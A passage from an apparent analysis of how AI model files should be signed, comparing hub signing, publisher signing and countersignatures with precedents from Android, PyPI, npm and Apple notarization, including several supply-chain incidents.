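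Draschbacher and Maar found ways to add malicious code even with the list in place. They edited the Android manifest of the Microsoft Loop app so that the phone loaded code from another package. The altered app showed a fake login screen, and bundletool still reported that its code was unchanged. The attack needs a second malicious package on the phone, which a compromised app store could supply. The researchers could not reproduce the whole attack because they didn't have Loop's app signing key, but an attacker inside the store would have it.

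App archiving also weakened the safeguard. Since October 2022, bundletool has added the hash of Google's placeholder code to every new list. A developer who signs the list therefore approves that code too, probably without knowing it.

Hardly any developers used code transparency. Draschbacher and Maar found it in 21 of the 1.5 million bundle apps on Google Play, from what appeared to be four development teams. They could confirm the developer's key for only 11 of the 21. They emailed the addresses listed for the other ten and had received no reply after three months. Some developers could not have used the feature, because a popular Facebook advertising library puts code where it makes the check fail. In a sample of 6,648 popular apps, about 22% had this kind of problem.

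Google still documents the feature, and its *bundletool* can still add and check the lists. For model hubs, the feature's history is a warning against relying on an optional safeguard that users have to check by hand. If a hub held publishers' keys and invited them to add their own second signature, few would probably do so unless the hub's download program checked for that signature automatically.

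### A lost model key strands nobody

Models have no equivalent of Android's update rule. If Marlpit lost its signing key, it could sign the next version of its model with a new key and tell users about the change. Some companies would have to change their settings to accept it, and a careful company would want proof that the announcement came from Marlpit. But the existing model would keep working, and anyone could download the next version. If Marlpit signed through Sigstore, it could lose only access to its account, which the login provider could help it recover.

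The problem that made Play App Signing attractive to developers is therefore minor for model publishers. Theft is a better reason to give keys to a platform, since Google surely protects them better than a five-person lab would. Sigstore's short-lived keys largely address theft too.

Without an update rule, publisher signing also protects model users less than developer signing protected Android users. An Android phone rejects an app update from a different signer, even if its owner has never heard of signatures. Someone who downloads a new version of Marlpit's model usually has no such protection unless they have set their software to expect a particular signer. Until download programs automatically check that the signer hasn't changed, Marlpit's users would lose less from the publisher handing its key to the platform than Android users did, but Marlpit would also gain less.

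### Hubs can usually leave the files alone

Google builds the APKs for Marlpit's chat app from the bundle Marlpit uploads, so Marlpit can't sign them before uploading. A model hub can usually serve the same bytes the publisher uploaded. When it does, Marlpit's signature on its weights still verifies after the download, and the hub has no technical need to replace it.

Even on Android, it is disputable whether Google needs to hold the signing keys. Draschbacher and Maar argue, as Murphy did, that developers could build the APKs for every kind of phone themselves, since Google only recombines parts that developers have supplied. They think building on Google's servers might be worthwhile only for adding features to apps after developers have submitted them. Google now promotes such features, including automatic translation by its Gemini models, as a benefit of letting it sign. A hub would be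 in a similar position if it converted weights to another format or repaired a template, as NVIDIA appears to have done with Llama. But it could sign the altered files in its own name and keep the publisher's signature on the originals.

Some models already reach users through Play App Signing. With Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)*, a developer can put models of up to 1.5 gigabytes each in an app bundle and choose which phones receive which version, such as a larger one for phones with more memory. The developer supplies every version, so Google doesn't have to create new weights. But the models go in the app's assets folder, which code transparency doesn't cover. If someone replaced Marlpit's weights on the way to the phone, the code check would still pass. Marlpit could sign the weights itself and have the app verify them before loading, but anyone able to alter the app and sign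 it again could also remove that check.

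## The case for publishers keeping their own keys

A signature protects users against a distributor only if the distributor cannot produce it. If only Marlpit can sign, a dishonest employee of the hub or an intruder in its systems can still replace Marlpit's weights, but the user's signature check will fail. Engineers call this end-to-end protection because it runs from the publisher to the user without depending on anyone in between.

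The case for publisher signing rests on that point, but it needs some further premises:

1. A hub, or someone who has broken into it, might change a model.
2. A signature check exposes the change only if whoever made it cannot also make a valid signature.
3. The publisher can keep its key or account out of the hub's reach.
4. Users know which signer to expect without taking the hub's word for it.
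5. The files that the publisher signed are the files that people run.

The second premise is nearly true by definition. A supporter of hub signing could answer that a public log would reveal an extra signature, but someone has to be reading the log, and users may have run the altered model before anyone notices the signature.

How often distributors go wrong is more debatable. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013), a proposal for signing on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, calls attacks on software repositories common "even in organizations with very good security practices". But a member of Python's security response team, writing in a forum thread about the proposal, knew of nobody who had corrupted PyPI's stored data in a way it would detect. The writer did see people uploading malicious packages every day, which the registry's records treated as legitimate. The writer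 still wanted publishers to sign, because without their signatures users can't decide whether to trust a package based on who uploaded it.

### Signing when training ends

A publisher with its own key can sign files before uploading them to the hub. Suppose Marlpit's training run finishes on Monday and an employee uploads the model on Thursday. On Tuesday, an intruder replaces one of the weight files on Marlpit's storage server. If the training job signed the manifest on Monday, Marlpit can detect the change by checking the files against it before the upload. If either Marlpit or the hub signs on Thursday instead, the signature covers the altered weights and every later check succeeds.

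Google describes three things an attacker could do in such a gap:

- change the weights slightly, and with them the model's behaviour
- add an "architectural backdoor", a new behaviour that only particular inputs trigger
- hide code in the saved file, to run on the user's computer

The gap is often longer than Marlpit's three days. One company may train a large model, a second may fine-tune it (train it further for a particular task), and a third may build it into an application, with the model passing through a public or internal hub at each handover. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, point out that nothing on a public hub shows whether an uploaded model matches what its makers intended during training. A hub's signature could not show this either, because the hub first receives the files at upload.

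Early signing can be a problem because a training job that signs automatically may sign many intermediate versions, including some that Marlpit later rejects for failing its safety tests. If one of these leaked, its signature would still be valid. This is a good reason to add another attestation at publication, as CoSAI recommends, to show that Marlpit chose to release the published version.

### IBM's Granite and Cohere's Command models

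IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, using the account Granite.Preview@ibm.com and its own login provider, and lists both on its website. Hugging Face, which hosts the models, therefore doesn't control the account, the login provider, or the page where users can check which signer to expect.

Few publishers could arrange all of that. Most would sign with an account at Google, Microsoft or GitHub, which is fine as long as the login provider and the hub are separate companies. If Marlpit put its model on Kaggle and signed with a Google account, it would gain much less independence from the hub, because Google owns Kaggle and could issue identity tokens in Marlpit's name.

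To check a Granite model, the user first makes sure git has fetched the large weight files, then installs the signing library and runs one command. The command specifies the signature file, the account and the login provider, and makes the program ignore git's own files. The instructions refer to version 1.0.1 of the library but install version 1.1.1, and they spell the account name with capitals in one place and without in another. If the program treats the two spellings as different accounts, a user who types the wrong one will see a failure that looks just like an attack.

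Cohere, a Canadian AI company, announced in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) that it had signed all the Command models it hosts on Hugging Face. Users need the signer's identity to verify these signatures, but the model cards (the descriptions on the models' pages) for Cohere Labs' *command-a-reasoning-08-2025* and *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4* don't give it. Both cards include commands for running the model in several programs but none for verifying it. The second model, which had 86,408 downloads in a month, came out after the announcement, so the announcement alone doesn't establish that Cohere signed it.

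Printing the identity on the card would help, though Cohere should publish it on its own website too, out of the hub's reach.

NVIDIA also belongs on this list for the models it trains itself. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* uses NVIDIA as its example to show that publishers have begun to sign.

### Which signer to expect

IBM and Cohere are well known, so a determined user can find out how they sign. Finding the right account for an unfamiliar lab is harder. CoSAI leaves this to the user, who must decide whether to trust the identity before checking the signature. If the signer turns out to have made a false claim, the user can stop trusting that signer.

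A company can make the decision once for all its staff. *Cold-Start Model Delivery* describes an add-on that inserts a signature check before a labelled job starts on Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers. Red Hat includes the add-on in one of its products. An administrator could enter Granite's account and login provider, and nobody else would have to remember them.

Individual users have no administrator, so they need a directory that lists the right signer for each model. The hub is the obvious organisation to run it, but publisher signing is supposed to guard against the hub. Python's developers worked on this problem more than ten years ago.

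### PEP 458 and PEP 480

PEP 458 would have PyPI sign packages. A companion proposal, *PEP 480* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2014), would let developers sign them as well. Both build on The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates that uses different keys for different jobs.

Under PEP 458, developers upload packages as before and PyPI automatically signs a list of them, using keys stored on its own servers. If a mirror or delivery network changes a package on its way to the user, the signature check fails. PyPI also regularly signs a short-lived statement identifying the latest list, so the user's software can detect when someone is sending it old files. A publisher's signature doesn't show whether a model is the latest version. Last year's Marlpit model still has a valid signature this year, even if Marlpit has since found a serious flaw in it, and a hub that cannot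 forge signatures can still hand it out as the newest version.

In PEP 458, Kuppusamy and colleagues assume that nobody steals the keys on PyPI's servers. They leave a break-in at PyPI itself to PEP 480, which works like this:

1. The developer's tools create a key pair, protect the secret half with a second password, and send the public half to PyPI.
2. PyPI adds the project and its public key to a list signed with a key on its servers, so the package is available immediately.
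3. Every few weeks, PyPI's administrators move new projects to another list, which they sign with a key kept away from the servers.
4. The user's installation program reads the list, learns which developer key to expect, and checks the package against it.

A project is still exposed until the move in step 3. After that, an intruder who controls PyPI's servers can't forge its packages without also stealing the developer's key. Users don't have to look up that key, because the registry lists it in a form that the intruder can't rewrite. The administrators could still list a false key, so the design protects against a break-in better than against a dishonest registry. A model hub could offer Marlpit the same service without ever being able to sign Marlpit's models from its servers.

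Nick Coghlan (2015) suggested a simpler scheme in *Surviving a Compromise of PyPI*. Developers would keep their own signed records, which they or anyone else could compare with what PyPI published. Any difference would be a reason to investigate. This would expose tampering only afterwards, but the registry would not need an offline key.

Most of the objections to PEP 480 concerned the burden on developers. PEP 480 itself warned that compulsory manual signing "is expected to render key signing an unused feature", and proposed automatic tools for that reason. But Moore (2014) reported not getting much from the section on automatic signing, partly because it explained the idea by comparison with miniLock, a program Moore had never heard of.

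In another message in *Surviving a Compromise of PyPI*, the writer argued that if a user installs 100 packages and the developers of 99 have signed them, an intruder at PyPI can still attack through the unsigned one. The writer saw no downside to PyPI holding keys, but suspected that developer signing might not be worth the effort.

This objection is much weaker for models. A Python program may depend on dozens of packages by different people, whereas someone running Marlpit's model usually needs only one set of weights and some software to load it. Marlpit's signature protects those weights even if no other lab signs anything. The objection is somewhat stronger when a model is a fine-tuned or merged version of other people's models, because the signature on the result doesn't show whether those models were tampered with beforehand.

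Participants in the forum thread on *PEP 458* noted that PyPI's signature would mean only "this is what was uploaded", and one suggested calling it "signed repository metadata" to distinguish it from signing by publishers. The proposal's title now uses that term instead of "package signing". Hubs that sign uploads could describe their signatures in similarly modest terms.

Both proposals have moved slowly. PEP 458 was awaiting funding in 2019, was approved by mid-2020, and was still being implemented when VMware's *Implementing PEP 458 to Secure PyPI Downloads* (2022) appeared. jku's *Implement PEP-458* (2020), a request to support it in pip, Python's standard installation program, was still open and marked "blocked" in May 2025. Supporters of hub signing can fairly point out that PEP 480, the developer-signing proposal, is still a draft. But the burden on developers can't explain all of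 the delay, because PEP 458, the registry-signing proposal, required nothing from developers, yet it had not reached pip's users after more than eleven years.

### Stolen accounts and small labs

The most serious objection to publisher signing is probably that a small lab may protect its signing account badly. Sigstore removes the long-lived key, but a thief can still get into Marlpit's account or the build job that signs for it. CoSAI recommends short-lived certificates partly because of the SolarWinds attack, which it presents as a case of a leaked key. But the attackers inserted their code into the company's build system and the company then signed the result, so short-lived certificates would not have prevented the attack.

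If the hub signs whatever arrives from Marlpit's account, a thief who takes over that account also gets the hub's signature. If Marlpit signs for itself, the thief needs both upload access and signing access. That advantage disappears if Marlpit uses one build job to upload and sign, which is the easiest setup. A lab that wants the extra protection should sign in a separate job, preferably the training job, and let few people change that job.

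A hub may be better than Marlpit at spotting suspicious logins, but it can watch for them and require two-step login without being able to sign for publishers. CoSAI also recommends that hubs check publishers' signatures at upload, though it notes that this adds little for users who verify the signature themselves.

### How much a few publishers could cover

Supporters of publisher signing can also reply that most small labs hardly matter, because people mostly download models from a few large publishers. Some evidence supports this. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2.67 million public models on Hugging Face in February 2026. Of the 967,002 that were at least six months old and larger than 300 mebibytes, only 66,909 (about 7%) had two or more likes.

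Downloads of well-known language models are highly concentrated among a few publishers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of these models and found that Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million of their 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026. In February alone, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, compared with 71.2 million for the next eight organisations combined. If those nine publishers signed everything they released, their signatures would cover a very large share of language model downloads from the original source.

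The results differ when the count includes other kinds of models and the people who repackage them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal records and counted each user at most once a day, which removes many of the automatic downloads that inflate public figures. It found that downloads are concentrated on a small number of models, with 2,875 accounting for 49.6% of the total between June 2020 and August 2025. But many of the publishers are not large companies. Among models less than a year old, DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14% of the latest year's downloads, and users with no listed affiliation had about a third. Three groups that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats had over 22%.

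Those conversions are the biggest gap in the case for publisher signing, because the original publisher's signature doesn't cover them. But few publishers make them. Liu and Tsai found only 61 behind the 198 popular GGUF repositories they assessed. They propose that whoever converts a model should sign a list of everything that went into the conversion, including the hash of the source weights, the settings, the calibration data and the build environment. Anyone could then repeat the conversion and compare the results. One compiler setting made the output identical on every platform they tested, and worsened the model's predictions of text by only 0.06%. For one repository, they also reproduced the earlier step from the original publisher's weights to the file the converter started from, so a chain of checks can extend back to weights the publisher has signed.

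A publisher can also do the conversion itself. Cohere Labs offers Command A+ in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions and recommends the 4-bit one for most uses. Cohere can sign all three, so a user who downloads the 4-bit version would need only Cohere's signature.

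## The case for two signatures, with Apple notarization as a precedent

Marlpit could sign its own model, and the hub could add a countersignature recording which account uploaded the files and what the hub checked. If users' software required both signatures, an attacker who compromised only the hub or only Marlpit's signing account couldn't forge both.

Apple has combined signatures in roughly this way since 2018. It signs all the apps in its App Store, as Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* explains. Developers who distribute Mac apps elsewhere sign them with their own keys and then submit them to Apple for notarization. Apple scans each app for malicious code and, if it finds none, issues a signed record called a ticket.

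### How notarization works

Suppose Marlpit makes a Mac version of its chat app and offers it on its own website. Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* and Apple's *All About Notarization*, a talk that its engineers gave in 2019, describe the process:

1. Apple issues Marlpit a Developer ID certificate, which ties Marlpit's name to its public key. Marlpit keeps the signing key.
2. Marlpit builds the app and signs it with that key.
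3. Marlpit sends a copy to Apple's notary service, an automated system that scans for malicious content and looks for signing mistakes. In the service's first year, 99% of submissions got an answer within 15 minutes.
4. If the service finds no problem, it creates a ticket and publishes it online. Marlpit can also attach the ticket to the app, which Apple calls stapling.
5. When a user first opens the app, a part of macOS called Gatekeeper checks Marlpit's signature and looks for a ticket, both in the app and on Apple's servers. If the ticket matches the app, the user sees the normal prompt and can open it.

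Since macOS 10.15, Macs on their default settings block new apps from outside the App Store unless they have both the developer's signature and Apple's notarization ticket. macOS checks for these automatically, whereas checking Android's code transparency requires running a separate program.

Mothers Ruin Software's *Notarization Tickets* describes what a ticket contains, as inferred from Apple's software. A ticket lists a hash for each piece of signed code and the time of notarization, and Apple signs the whole ticket. Each hash is computed from a longer list of hashes that covers the program and its accompanying files, much like the root hash of a model's manifest. The developer signs this same hash, so both signatures refer to the same code. Apple stores the ticket in a place that the signature check ignores, so attaching it doesn't break the developer's signature.

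The person who submits an app for notarization need not be the one who signed it. Apple says anyone in the distribution chain can submit an app. A shop that sells an old Mac program could therefore have it notarized without asking the developer to sign it again.

Apple never receives Marlpit's signing key. An intruder in the notary service could issue a ticket for an altered app but couldn't sign the app with Marlpit's key, whereas Google can sign an altered Android app with the app's usual key. Apple still has authority over names, because it issues the certificates and could in principle issue another one in Marlpit's name for a key that Apple holds. It also writes the software that checks apps, so a dishonest Apple wouldn't need to forge anything. A model hub has no such control over its users' computers, and countersigning would leave it with less power than Apple has.

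### OpenAI's exposed certificates

In 2026, notarization helped OpenAI with a problem that its own signature could not solve. On 31 March, attackers published a malicious version of axios, a widely used JavaScript library. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that a build job for signing the company's Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version. The job had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, but decided to replace it.

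Revoking the old certificate immediately could have blocked genuine apps as well as fakes, because macOS blocks new downloads and first launches of anything signed with a revoked certificate. So OpenAI arranged with Apple to stop new notarizations under the old certificate. A thief could still have signed a fake ChatGPT app, but Macs would have blocked it by default because it had no notarization ticket. This arrangement gave users about a month to update before the revocation on 8 May. OpenAI also reviewed everything notarized under the old certificate and found nothing unexpected.

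The company did the same in May, when another attack exposed source code repositories that contained signing certificates, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026).

The protection had a gap at the start because the build job also had access to the notarization credentials. A thief who acted quickly could have submitted a fake before OpenAI noticed. Apple's scan would then have been the main obstacle, although the submission would have shown up in the records later.

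### Malware with Apple's ticket

A notarization ticket means only that Apple received a copy of the code and found no known malware in it. On 28 August 2020, Peter Dantini noticed that a website imitating Homebrew, a popular tool for Mac programmers, was offering a fake Flash update that Apple had notarized. Patrick Wardle of Objective-See, a Mac security site, identified it as Shlayer, a well-known program that installs unwanted advertising software. Kaspersky, a security company, estimated that one Mac in ten had encountered Shlayer in 2019.

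Apple revoked the certificates that day. By Sunday the site was serving nearly identical malware under another developer's name, again with a valid notarization ticket. Its signing timestamp was from Friday afternoon.

The Tom's Guide article *This dangerous Mac malware was 'approved' by Apple* quotes Thomas Reed of Malwarebytes, who compared the notarized version of the Shlayer malware with older ones and found little difference. Reed concluded that either a trivial change had defeated Apple's scan or the scan had never checked for Shlayer. Apple replied that it had revoked the malware and disabled the developer's account, and that notarization lets it respond quickly when malware turns up.

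Malware still gets through notarization. *From ClickFix to code signed* (Xhaflaire, 2025) describes a notarized Mac app that fetched its malicious script from a server after the user opened it, so Apple presumably never had the script to scan. Apple revoked the certificate after Xhaflaire's employer, the security company Jamf, reported the app.

A blogger quoted in *Notarized Mac App That Downloads Malware* had predicted an attack of this kind in 2019 and calls notarization "security theater". That criticism is fair if the scan is meant to keep out all malware. But a second signature also gives Apple a record of each developer's releases and a way to block a single version, and OpenAI relied on these rather than on the scan. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) made a similar defence after the Shlayer case, arguing that notarization would be useless as the only protection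 but is one layer of several. Blocking also carries risks. The Eclectic Light Company reported that an automated Apple system had disabled a legitimate developer's apps earlier that month.

A hub's scan of a model would probably catch even less than Apple's notarization scan. A scanner can look for code hidden in the files, but a backdoor in the weights is much harder to spot. If a hub countersigns its scan results, it should name the scanner and report "no known malware found" rather than use words such as "safe" or "verified".

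### npm and PyPI

Package registries also combine signatures, and they resemble model hubs more closely than Apple does. npm signs every package's name, version and hash with its own key. npm's *About registry signatures* presents this as protection against someone who controls a mirror or proxy and alters packages in transit.

Since 2023, an npm publisher's build job has been able to sign a statement through Sigstore that links the package to its source code and build instructions. The registry checks the signature and the identity behind it before accepting the package (GitHub, *Introducing npm package provenance*, 2023). For these packages, npm also signs a "publish attestation" stating that an authorised user published the package (npm, *Generating provenance statements*). OpenSSF's *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* (2023) recommends that other registries also sign publish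 attestations, with a long-lived key kept in dedicated hardware and an entry in Sigstore's public log.

Users can check both npm's signatures and the publishers' with one command, described in npm's *Viewing package provenance*, but they have to run it after installing. The command reports an error if npm's signature is missing (npm's *Verifying registry signatures* suggests that an attacker may have removed it). A change to npm's program by bdehamer (2023) made the command fetch npm's public keys from Sigstore instead of from npm itself. An intruder at npm therefore can't just replace the keys the way an intruder at NVIDIA's catalog could replace the certificate.

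PyPI has a similar system. *PEP 740* (Woodruff, Tuesca and Ingram, 2024) requires the registry to verify every attestation uploaded with a package and to reject the upload if one fails. PyPI used to accept signatures it couldn't check, but stopped in 2023 because nobody could match most of them to a public key. The new format also lets PyPI or an outside auditor add attestations later.

PEP 740 doesn't reduce users' dependence on PyPI's honesty. As Woodruff and colleagues point out, a registry that can alter a package can also alter or omit its attestations. Users can catch an omission only if their software already expects an attestation. Python's new lock files, which list the exact packages a project uses, can help. According to snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*, they can record each file's publisher, down to the repository and build job, so that software can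 check it again later.

### One missing signature and 84 valid ones

In the axios attack that reached OpenAI, the publisher's signature was missing. The attacker had taken over a maintainer's npm account and published version 1.14.1 directly from it. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) found that the previous version, 1.14.0, carried a record showing that it came from the project's build job on GitHub, while 1.14.1 had no such record. npm presumably signed 1.14.1 like any other package, so a user who checked only npm's signature would have seen nothing wrong.

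The malicious version was available for about three hours. VentureBeat reported that checking for the publisher's evidence was optional and that the registry did not reject the package for lacking it. OpenSSF had already recommended a suitable rule in 2023: once a package has had provenance, the registry should refuse any version without it unless the maintainers have announced the change in advance. An attacker who controls a maintainer's account might also be able to make that announcement, so a hub that adopts the rule should add a waiting period or require a second person's approval.

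Six weeks later, other attackers published correctly signed malicious packages. They got their code into the build job of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, and took the job's identity token from the computer's memory. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from SLSA, a project that sets security levels for software builds, counts 84 malicious package files. Their attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and build job, so a check for the expected publisher would have passed. Because registry checks don't help against this attack, the build system has to keep builds from interfering with each other and keep the signing identity away from the code they run.

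SLSA also recommends independent rebuilders, who build the same source code on their own machines. If their result differs from the published package, something is wrong. Retraining Marlpit's model to check its weights would rarely be practical. Repeating a conversion takes much less computation, and Liu and Tsai have shown that it can reproduce a quantized file exactly. A hub could repeat the conversion of a popular quantized copy and countersign it if the results match, which would give users better evidence than a malware scan.

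### What a model hub would countersign

SLSA's article describes a "verification summary", in which a trusted verifier examines several pieces of evidence and signs one statement of the result. A hub's countersignature on a model could take this form. When Marlpit uploads its four files and its signature, the hub would verify the signature, scan the files and sign a statement like this one:

| Field | Entry for Marlpit's release | Why include it |
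|---|---|---|
| Model and version | marlpit/chat, version 1.2 | Nobody can pass off another model or version as this one |
| Root hash of the manifest | 7be2…90c4 | Ties the statement to these exact files |
| Hash of the publisher's signature file | e13a…5f08 | Reveals if someone later removes or replaces Marlpit's signature |
| Signer | releases@marlpit.example, through Google | Records whose signature the hub accepted |
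| Upload | Account "marlpit", 12 May 2026, 14:05 UTC | Records who sent the files and when |
| Uncovered files | README.md | Warns about files that Marlpit's signature leaves out |
| Scan | Scanner name and version; no known malware found | Limits the claim to what the hub checked |

The hub would be saying, "On 12 May we received these files from Marlpit's account, with a valid signature by this signer, and our scanner found no known malware." The hub would make no claim about who trained the model or how well the model behaves, because it doesn't know.

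If Marlpit forgot to sign its chat template, the template would appear in the list of uncovered files, and the hub could warn Marlpit before users download anything.

The hub would sign its statement with its own key and record it in a public log. It would also have to store the statement where it doesn't interfere with Marlpit's signature, because added files can make OMS verification fail. Apple solved the same problem by putting its ticket in a place the signature check doesn't cover. A hub could serve the countersignature from a separate address, or the verification program could skip the countersignature file.

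The user's download program should then accept the model only if it can confirm four things:

1. Marlpit's signature is valid and comes from the expected account and login provider. The program should get these from Marlpit's website, a company's settings or an earlier download, and not from the countersignature.
2. The hub's countersignature is valid, according to a public key that came with the program or from a third party such as Sigstore.
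3. Both signatures refer to the same manifest, and the files on disk match it.
4. The countersignature names the model and version that the user asked for.

Someone who downloads a Marlpit model for the first time may have no independent way to know who should have signed it. The program could accept the signer the hub names and record it, as a lock file does. The first download would then depend on the hub as much as it would under hub signing, but later downloads would get much the same protection as Android's update rule provides. If Marlpit changes its signing account, the program should stop and ask for confirmation.

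### When one signature is missing

A program that finds only one signature shouldn't always refuse the model, since there are harmless reasons for either to be absent.

| Marlpit's signature | Hub's countersignature | Likely explanation | What the program should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Valid | Normal release | Load the model |
| Valid | Missing | The files came from another site, or the hub withheld or withdrew its statement | Load only if the user allows other sources |
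| Missing | Valid | Marlpit never signed, or someone else used its upload account | Refuse if Marlpit has signed before; otherwise label the model "publisher did not sign" |
| Invalid or from another signer | Valid | Altered files, a new signing account or an impostor | Refuse until the user has confirmed the change |
| Missing | Missing | An ordinary unsigned download | Treat the source as unknown |

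Suppose a thief gets into Marlpit's signing account but not its hub account. The thief can sign altered weights and put them on another website, but they won't have the hub's countersignature, so a company that requires both signatures will reject them. If the thief has only the hub account, the hub should refuse the unsigned upload because Marlpit's earlier versions were signed, but a thief with both accounts gets both signatures.

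An intruder at the hub can replace the weights and issue a new countersignature for them, but can't produce Marlpit's signature. The intruder's best option would be to remove that signature so the release looks unsigned. This works on users whose programs have no record that Marlpit signs its releases, which is why keeping such a record is useful.

If Marlpit lost control of its signing account, it could also follow OpenAI's example by asking the hub to stop countersigning anything from that account. Existing versions would keep both signatures and go on working while Marlpit told users about its new account. If the hub did not countersign releases at all, Marlpit would have to warn every user who trusted the old account.

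Withdrawing a countersignature after release is harder. If Marlpit found a serious flaw in version 1.2, the hub could publish a notice of withdrawal, but a server without an internet connection would still accept the countersignature it had stored. Apple has the same problem with stapled tickets, so Gatekeeper also checks online. A hub could make its countersignatures expire after a few months, but offline users would then have to fetch new ones.

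### Added complexity

Two signatures mean two keys to look after, more ways for a check to fail, and more error messages that users won't understand. Mac developers have also had to do extra work that has little to do with signatures. Apple requires new apps to adopt a set of protections called the hardened runtime, and developers who sign by hand have to sign every component separately, starting with the innermost.

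Models should be easier to handle than the software Apple notarizes. One signature covers Marlpit's whole manifest, and the hub's countersignature requires no work from Marlpit. Marlpit only has to create the signature that publisher signing already requires, and PyPI has shown how to make that easier. According to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), publishers who log in through their build jobs and use PyPI's official upload tool get attestations by default, usually without changing anything. Hugging Face now has the same kind of login and could supply a similar tool. A hub that made its countersignature compulsory could add conditions later, as Apple has, so hubs should offer the countersignature but keep it optional.

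For labs that still won't sign, the hub can issue the same statement with the signer field marked "none". Users would get nearly all the benefits of a signature made with the hub's own key, and nobody would mistake the statement for a publisher's signature. OpenSSF likewise advises registries not to require provenance for every package, because some registries have a duty to let anyone publish quickly.

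### Users who check only the hub's mark

People may look for the hub's badge and ignore the publisher's signature, which would mean trusting the hub completely. Wardle likewise worried that Mac users who believed Apple's claims would fully trust anything Apple had notarized.

They would be no worse off than if the hub had been the only signer, and slightly better off because the hub would have checked Marlpit's signature at upload and could have rejected an unsigned version from a stolen account. The careful users would still have a signature that the hub can't forge, and any of them who discovered a substitution could warn everyone else.

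Better labels would help somewhat. A hub could show "signed by releases@marlpit.example" and "received by the hub" as separate facts, with no general "verified" badge. But most people will never read the labels, so the software has to check both signatures, as Gatekeeper does. Ideally the check would run in a program that the hub doesn't control, such as the library that loads the model or the Kubernetes add-on that companies already use. If it ran only in the hub's own download program, an intruder able to change that program could switch off the check for Marlpit's signature and leave the check for the hub's in place.

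## Whether publishers would sign without the hub's help

Hub signing is worth its risks only if publishers would otherwise sign rarely or badly. In 2023, most publishers signed both rarely and badly. Since then, signing has become far more common on package registries, largely because upload tools started signing for people, which they do without giving the registry anyone's key.

### Four registries in 2023

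Schorlemmer and colleagues compared four registries that take different approaches to signing. They checked about 475,000 packages, each with at least five versions between 2015 and 2023, counting commits as versions on Hugging Face. Because developers can't be randomly assigned to registries, they assumed that developers behave much the same on all four and looked for the effects of each registry's rules and tools.

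| Registry | Policy on signing | Signed in 2023 | Valid, of those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required since 2005 | 97.1% of files | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% of image versions | 100% |
| PyPI | Discouraged from 2018, ended in May 2023 | 0.2% of files | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | None | 0.1% of commits | 23.9% |

Docker Hub's signing tool made every signature valid, but 99% of image versions still had no signature. Evidently, difficulty isn't the only reason publishers don't sign, and a better tool isn't enough if they have to decide to use it.

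On Maven Central and PyPI, more than 99% of signature failures occurred because the public key had expired, gone missing or been revoked. Only 0.2% of Maven Central's signatures were themselves wrong. The study counted a signature as invalid if its key had expired by the time of the check, even if the key was good when the developer signed. Counting those signatures as valid would raise Maven Central's share of valid signatures to roughly 85%. Sigstore avoids most of these failures, so publishers can fix most of the quality problem without the hub.

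The Hugging Face figure is harder to interpret because the researchers didn't have users' public keys. They had to count a signature as valid if the website marked it as valid, and couldn't find out why three-quarters of the signatures failed.

Registries' own decisions had the clearest effect on how many people signed. PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing in March 2018, and signing fell. Docker Hub made image versions and security scans more prominent in September 2019, and signing rose from early 2020. Attacks had no measurable effect on signing. A break-in at Docker Hub in April 2019 forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts, but they didn't start signing, and signing didn't visibly change on any of the four registries after the SolarWinds attack.

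Schorlemmer and colleagues also found that packages with one signature were much more likely to get others. On Hugging Face, the chance that a commit was signed rose from 0.07% to 15.1% once an earlier commit in the same repository had been signed. They conclude that the first signature is the hardest. That may be right, but the few people who care enough to sign once are also the most likely to sign again, which could explain the increase.

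These figures predate the OMS format, and nobody seems to have published a newer count for models. The page for *modelvet*, a program that checks downloaded models, describes OMS signatures as "essentially unadopted on Hugging Face today". That is one developer's impression, but it fits the short list of known signers, mostly large companies such as IBM and Cohere. Small labs like Marlpit probably still sign very little.

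### PGP signatures on PyPI

The best evidence that publisher signing can fail is PyPI's experience with PGP, the older system in which people manage their own long-lived keys. A participant in the forum thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* found signatures on 4% of uploads in 2016, compared with 0.3% in 2023.

Users could meaningfully check signatures from only 36% of the PGP keys used to sign packages on PyPI over three years, according to *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023). The 1,069 keys had made about 50,000 signatures. About 30% of the keys were not on any major public key server, and nearly half of the rest had expired or had nothing valid tying them to an owner. PyPI then stopped accepting PGP signatures.

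Hardly anyone had been checking PyPI's GPG signatures. Warsaw (2016), in *PyPI and GPG Signatures*, quotes Donald Stufft, a PyPI administrator, who knew of only one tool that verified them, uscan, which packagers for the Debian operating system use. The packager had to enter the expected key by hand. When a check failed, Stufft said, Debian often turned off checking for that project or accepted the new key without investigating. In *Pre-PEP discussion*, a thread about dropping PGP signatures for Python itself, a Debian packager had just learned that Debian wasn't using them to verify Python's source files.

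Supporters of hub signing could fairly cite PyPI's experience, but it shows what happens when a registry gives publishers no help, which is a different policy from helping them sign with an identity they control. PyPI left publishers to create keys, protect them for years and distribute the public keys. It accepted the signatures they uploaded without checking them, and for the last five years of this policy it discouraged publishers from signing.

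### What changed when tools signed by default

PyPI replaced PGP with attestations in 2024. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of the year's uploads included an attestation, more than fifty times the final share with PGP signatures.

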